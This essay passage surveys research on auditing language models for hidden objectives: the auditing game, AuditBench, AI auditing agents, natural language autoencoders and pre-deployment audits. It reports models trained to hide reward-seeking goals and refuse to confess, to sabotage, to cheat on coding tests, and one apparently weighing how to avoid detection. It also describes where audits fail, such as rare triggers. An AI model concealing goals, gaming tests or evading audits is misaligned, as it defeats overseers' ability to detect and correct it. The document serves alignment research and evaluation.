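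AI can do more careful work at a higher price per item. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) had an AI agent propose competing explanations of a feature and repeatedly test them on prompts designed to tell them apart. Its explanations were better than labels written in one attempt, and it left a record that people could audit. If this took 100 times as much AI labour, labelling 30 million features would still cost only $3 million, which is worth spending. Auditing the records would again take people's time.

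People could audit a random sample, but this works badly when only a few labels matter. Checking 1% of 30 million labels at five minutes each takes 12.5 person-years and gives a good estimate of the overall error rate. But if ten features represent the hidden objective, the sample has only about a 10% chance of including any of them. To have a 95% chance of including at least one, people would have to check 26% of the labels, which takes about 325 person-years, and they would also have to recognise the feature.

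A second AI could check the first, which would help with careless mistakes but less with errors that both models tend to make. In a 2020 post, Filan set the stricter condition that no machine-learning system should carry out the analysis or interpret its results unless people had already made that system transparent and verified it. This could happen in stages, with verified systems helping to verify the next. No useful language model meets that condition today, because nobody has a whole-model account of one.

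## Searching for a hidden objective without a full account

Developers who worry about a hidden objective can run an audit without first explaining the whole model. An audit is a time-limited search for one kind of problem. Auditors may question the model, search its training data, examine its activations, or do all three. An audit can take hours instead of thousands of person-years, but its value depends on how often it would find a hidden objective when one exists. Researchers measure this by planting an objective in a model and asking auditors who know nothing about the objective to investigate.

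### The auditing game

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an early test of this kind. One group of researchers trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to seek high scores from reward models, the AI systems that score a chatbot's answers during training. They invented 52 flaws in how reward models give scores, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They first trained the model on documents that presented all 52 flaws as real, and then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model began to exploit the other five as well. The only link between the 52 behaviours is the model's belief that reward models score them highly, so the researchers concluded that it had acquired a general objective of getting high scores. At first the model readily revealed this objective, so they also trained it to keep the objective secret.

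Four teams then investigated the model. After a period of open-ended work, each team learned of one of the 52 behaviours and had to say what caused it and what else the model did for the same reason. The three teams with access to the training data gave the right answer, and the fourth team, which had no access, failed.

The teams questioned the model in several ways. When they asked it to rate its own personality, it output a score of 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. When they wrote the opening words of its answer, the rest sometimes showed that it was avoiding any mention of reward models. The winning teams made their breakthrough when they found the few training documents that described the flaws. They could then read the list of flaws or prompt the model for everything it could output on the subject.

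One researcher on the best-performing team found those documents in 90 minutes, about as long as it takes to explain a single output with an attribution graph. The team gave the model a sentence about an AI "with potentially concerning behaviors", looked at which sparse autoencoder features became active, and read the training passages that activated those features most. One feature led them to the invented flaws.

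It is less clear how much interpretability contributed to this success. Anthropic later searched the training data for passages similar in meaning to the same sentence, without using the model's activations, and this worked equally well. The autoencoder did better when the starting point was an omelette recipe in which the model had included chocolate. Searching for similar passages returned only more recipes, whereas the features active while the model wrote the recipe included some for reward-model flaws. Switching those features on and off showed that they helped cause the model to include chocolate. An auditor who has noticed odd behaviour but has no theory about it starts from a similar position, so the omelette result is the better argument for interpretability. Anthropic still concludes that the work does not show whether interpretability helps audits in practice.

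Four teams are also too few to give a useful success rate. Even if their attempts had been equal, three of the four succeeding would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as low as 25%.

### An objective that was always active

Lindsey and colleagues studied the same kind of model with attribution graphs. They trained a CLT with 10 million features and found one that is active on text about the invented flaws. It was also active on all 100 short dialogues they tried, whatever the subject. When they removed the "Human" and "Assistant" speaker labels, the feature was active on only one of the 100 texts, a request for a poem about Paris, and one of the invented flaws concerns poems. Five related features were active on between 19% and 100% of the dialogues, and on at most 3% of the texts without labels. Training had apparently tied the objective to the character of the Assistant.

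The graphs show how the objective affects what the model writes. After writing a poem, the model usually adds a rhyme about having written it, which nobody directly trained it to do. Features for reward-model flaws combine with features for poetry to promote the extra rhyme, and suppressing the flaw features reduced its probability from about 48% to 12%. The model also recommends chocolate as a soup ingredient, a kind of answer that training rewarded directly. In that graph, most of the influence came through ordinary cooking features. An auditor who explained only the soup answer could easily conclude that the model had learned a bad habit rather than an objective.

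This objective took little effort to find because any dialogue would reveal it. Auditors could list the features that are active with the speaker labels and inactive without them, and inspect only those instead of explaining a dialogue in full. Lindsey and colleagues suggest inspecting such features to audit a model's most ingrained characteristics.

The study does not show how long a blind search would take, because the researchers already knew the objective. If the comparison left 1,000 features, reading them at five minutes each would take about two working weeks, and the reader would still have to recognize the important one. The CLT's training text also included the invented documents, and without them it might have had no feature for the flaws.

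The comparison would probably fail if the objective depended on a trigger. If the trigger appears in one dialogue in 1,000, a sample of 100 dialogues has only about a 10% chance of including it.

### Replacing the auditors with AI

In July 2025, Anthropic gave the same game to AI agents that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent won 13% of the time and tended to fixate on its early ideas. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the rate to 42%. Four independent attempts, each with a 13% chance of winning, would succeed about as often if someone could always recognise the right answer among them. Searching the data and using interpretability tools were both key to winning. Anthropic had used this game to develop the agents, so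 they might do worse on an unfamiliar one.

In a real model, there may be no small set of documents that explains the objective, so Anthropic repeated the game in 2026 without giving the auditor any training data. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced the new tool used in this test, the natural language autoencoder (NLA). An NLA consists of two modified copies of the model under study. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the description has to contain information about the activation.

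Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an AI auditor with this tool won 12% to 15% of the time.

| Auditor | Training data | Interpretability tools | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three human teams | Yes | Available to at least some teams | 3 of 3 |
| One human team | No | Not stated | 0 of 1 |
| One AI agent | Yes | Yes | 13% |
| Many AI agents, combined | Yes | Yes | 42% |
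| AI auditor | No | Yes, but no NLA | Under 3% |
| AI auditor | No | NLA | 12% to 15% |

Without training data, nearly all the success came from one interpretability tool, but the auditor still failed at least 85% of the time. The older tools may have done badly partly because Anthropic trained the sparse autoencoders for this test on generic text, which did not include the invented documents.

NLAs also take a lot of compute to run, since they write hundreds of tokens for every activation. At 300 tokens each, describing one layer's activations over a 5,000-token response would take 1.5 million tokens. The descriptions can also be wrong. Some mention phrases that don't occur in the text, which is easy to check, but an invented motive would be much harder to detect. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) identifies a related problem with activation oracles, language models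 that answer questions about another model's activations. Current oracles don't provide a reliable estimate of how likely each answer is to be right, which an auditor needs to know.

### Fifty-six planted behaviours

A tool that works on one planted objective may fail on another. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Some, such as flattering the user, appear in most conversations. Others, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, appear only in particular contexts. The researchers trained each behaviour into the model with either documents that describe it or example conversations. They then trained the model not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method, which gave 56 models in all. Models trained with the stronger method confessed on only 1% to 2% of test prompts.

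An AI agent audited each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It wrote 25,000 tokens per audit, not counting what the tools returned, and then made ten guesses. With ordinary chat alone, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of audits. The three best tools, none of which uses the model's activations, raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%. In the best one, a helper model writes many varied openings, and the audited model continues each as plain text outside the chat format.

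Tools that do use activations helped only with the models that were easiest to audit.

| How the researchers planted the behaviour | Training against confession | Average change from adding an activation-based tool |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | From 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Example conversations | Weaker | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | Stronger | Down 3.5 points |
| Example conversations | Stronger | Down 3.8 points |

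Interpretability made a large difference in some cases. On one model that opposes AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 audits with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle. But it succeeded in 15 with each of two of the text-only tools, so interpretability was not necessary even for this model.

The weakness comes partly from how the agent used the evidence. For a model that cheats on programming tests, the autoencoder returned features for the format of programming problems. The agent then asked general questions about coding and never tested for cheating. More capable agents might do better with the same tools. Barez and colleagues also report that activation oracles have not clearly helped interpretability agents.

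One group of models in the benchmark gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treats everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this through chat, and none of the activation-based tools helped. The sparse autoencoder and the activation oracle both used 50 generic prompts. If none of those prompts mentioned Anthropic, nothing in them would have activated the features involved.

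Another text-only tool had the model write the user's messages. The model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent tested how the model treated such users. The agent found the trigger without analysing any weights, and the success rate rose to 15 of 16 audits on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. This probably worked because the training material mentioned Anthropic researchers so often. The model would be much less likely to produce a trigger that had appeared in only a few training examples.

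Other methods address part of the trigger problem. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* summarises a 2024 result that simple probes, which look for a pattern in a model's activations, can detect when a model with a planted trigger is about to misbehave. These probes do not find the trigger before it appears. Introspection adapters, a method from April 2026, train a model to report behaviours learned in fine-tuning. An honest report would reveal the behaviour without the trigger, but the method may not work for objectives that developed earlier in training.

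### Audits before release

Developers have begun to use these tools on models they plan to release. Anthropic used its agents to audit Claude Opus 4, and some of their findings appear in the system card, the report a developer publishes about a new model. One agent holds hundreds of probing conversations in parallel. In tests it found seven of ten planted behaviours, but it also produced many suspicious transcripts for a person to review.

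Anthropic later used NLAs in its audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. In a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding, the NLA descriptions showed signs 16% of the time that Claude suspected it was being tested, although it never wrote this down. The figure was 26% on a standard set of coding problems and under 1% in real conversations. Good behaviour in those tests is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. When Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, the descriptions suggested that it was considering how to avoid detection.

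None of this shows how often such an audit would catch a dangerous model. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's methods on five models. A person working with an AI agent identified all three models that researchers had trained to sabotage the company and did not flag the two harmless ones. The saboteurs were not trained to conceal their aims, so the test provides little evidence about hidden objectives. Three successes are also too few to show that the method rarely fails, and the same is true of the three test models in Anthropic's safety-case sketch.

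### What a clean audit shows

A developer who finds nothing can calculate how much suspicion should remain. Let *q* be the probability, before the audit, that the model has a hidden objective, and let *r* be the chance that the audit finds an objective if there is one. If the audit never raises a false alarm, the probability after a clean result is

q(1 − r) / (1 − qr)

The table starts from a 10% probability that the model has a hidden objective. The values for *r* are success rates from searches for deliberately planted objectives, which assumes that a real one would be equally easy to find.

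| Chance of finding an objective | Where it comes from | Suspicion after a clean audit |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | AI auditor without training data or NLAs | 9.7% |
| 15% | AI auditor with NLAs and no training data | 8.6% |
| 42% | Combined AI agents with training data | 6.1% |
| 58% | Best AuditBench tool | 4.5% |
| 75% | Human teams in the auditing game | 2.7% |
| 99.1% | Needed to reduce suspicion to 0.1% | 0.1% |

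Lindsey and colleagues judge their own methods similarly. They write that finding no problem would probably justify only a "very modest update" against the hypothesis that a model is dangerous, because there is a significant chance they would have missed one.

The right value of *r* for a real objective could be lower than any measured value. Sheshadri and colleagues planted their behaviours with narrow fine-tuning, which changes a small and fairly readable part of a model. A goal that developed gradually might be spread more widely. Auditors of a planted objective can also compare the model with an unaltered copy, as some tests in *How to train your model organism* (2026) do, but no such copy exists for an objective that formed throughout training. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether the gains from interpretability tools on planted behaviours carry over to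 natural ones.

The value could also be higher, because the AuditBench agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and stopped after 25,000 tokens. A developer can use stronger agents and run much longer audits. But longer audits help less when every attempt fails for the same reason. On the AuditBench models that were hardest to audit, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

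False alarms are also a problem in practice. In AuditBench, a grader who knows the planted behaviour checks whether any of the ten guesses is right. In a real audit, somebody has to test all ten, and some evidence will point to problems that don't exist. When Sheshadri and colleagues altered the models' activations to make them more honest, the models often generated false confessions of misalignment.

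### Is partial understanding enough?

In April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the equivalent of an MRI scan for AI that would reliably find most of a model's problems. He was optimistic about achieving this in five to ten years, according to *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), in which Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that the plan is unlikely to work.

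Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, expects less than Amodei does. In July 2025, he told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that no field of safety research should promise confidence that a model isn't deceptive, but that "mediumly reliably finding deceptive AI is incredibly helpful". He wants developers to combine several imperfect safeguards, so that one catches what another misses. If three safeguards each independently miss half of all hidden objectives, together they miss one in eight. But if they all miss the same half, the second and third add nothing. Nearly every tool failed on some of the AuditBench models, which is a reason to expect some overlap in what safeguards miss.

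Wiblin sums up the hope as picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time. Suppose a tool can detect nine concepts in ten, and detects each of those on 90% of the inputs where it is active. If the hidden objective uses a detectable concept and is always active, two inputs give a 99% chance of seeing it. If it uses one of the other concepts, the tool will miss it on every input. The chance of finding the objective is therefore at most 90%, so finding nothing would at best reduce a 10% suspicion to about 1%. That would be much better than current audits, but would not rule out a hidden objective. Wiblin raised this objection with Nanda, saying that the deception could be in the part that nobody understands.

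Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that even this much is achievable by studying a model's parts. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind might take up a kilobyte, a billion times less. They argue that if such a short description captured what the model does, developers could probably have built a much simpler model. A short explanation also has to leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. They cite a 2023 DeepMind study in which researchers spent months on the parts of the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla involved in one task, and found that those parts did less well when the format of the task changed slightly.

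The argument about length gives strong reason to doubt that one person could hold an account of the whole model in mind, but an audit does not need such an account. The answer to the auditing game fits in a sentence because the auditors were looking for one fact about the model and could ignore the rest. People also work with programs too large to memorise, looking up the parts they need.

The argument about unusual cases is harder to answer. In the networks that find the largest number in a list, shorter proofs guaranteed the right answer on fewer inputs. In AuditBench, the activation-based tools all missed the models that favour Anthropic researchers, which behave oddly only in an unusual case. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to study patterns of activity across many neurons, and use them to detect or change traits such as honesty. This approach has the same difficulty, because researchers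 need examples in which the pattern occurs. Its results in AuditBench were mixed. Steering models towards honesty reduced the agent's success rate from 35.5% to 22.3%, but steering them with a pattern taken from prompts that elicit confessions was among the most useful activation-based methods.
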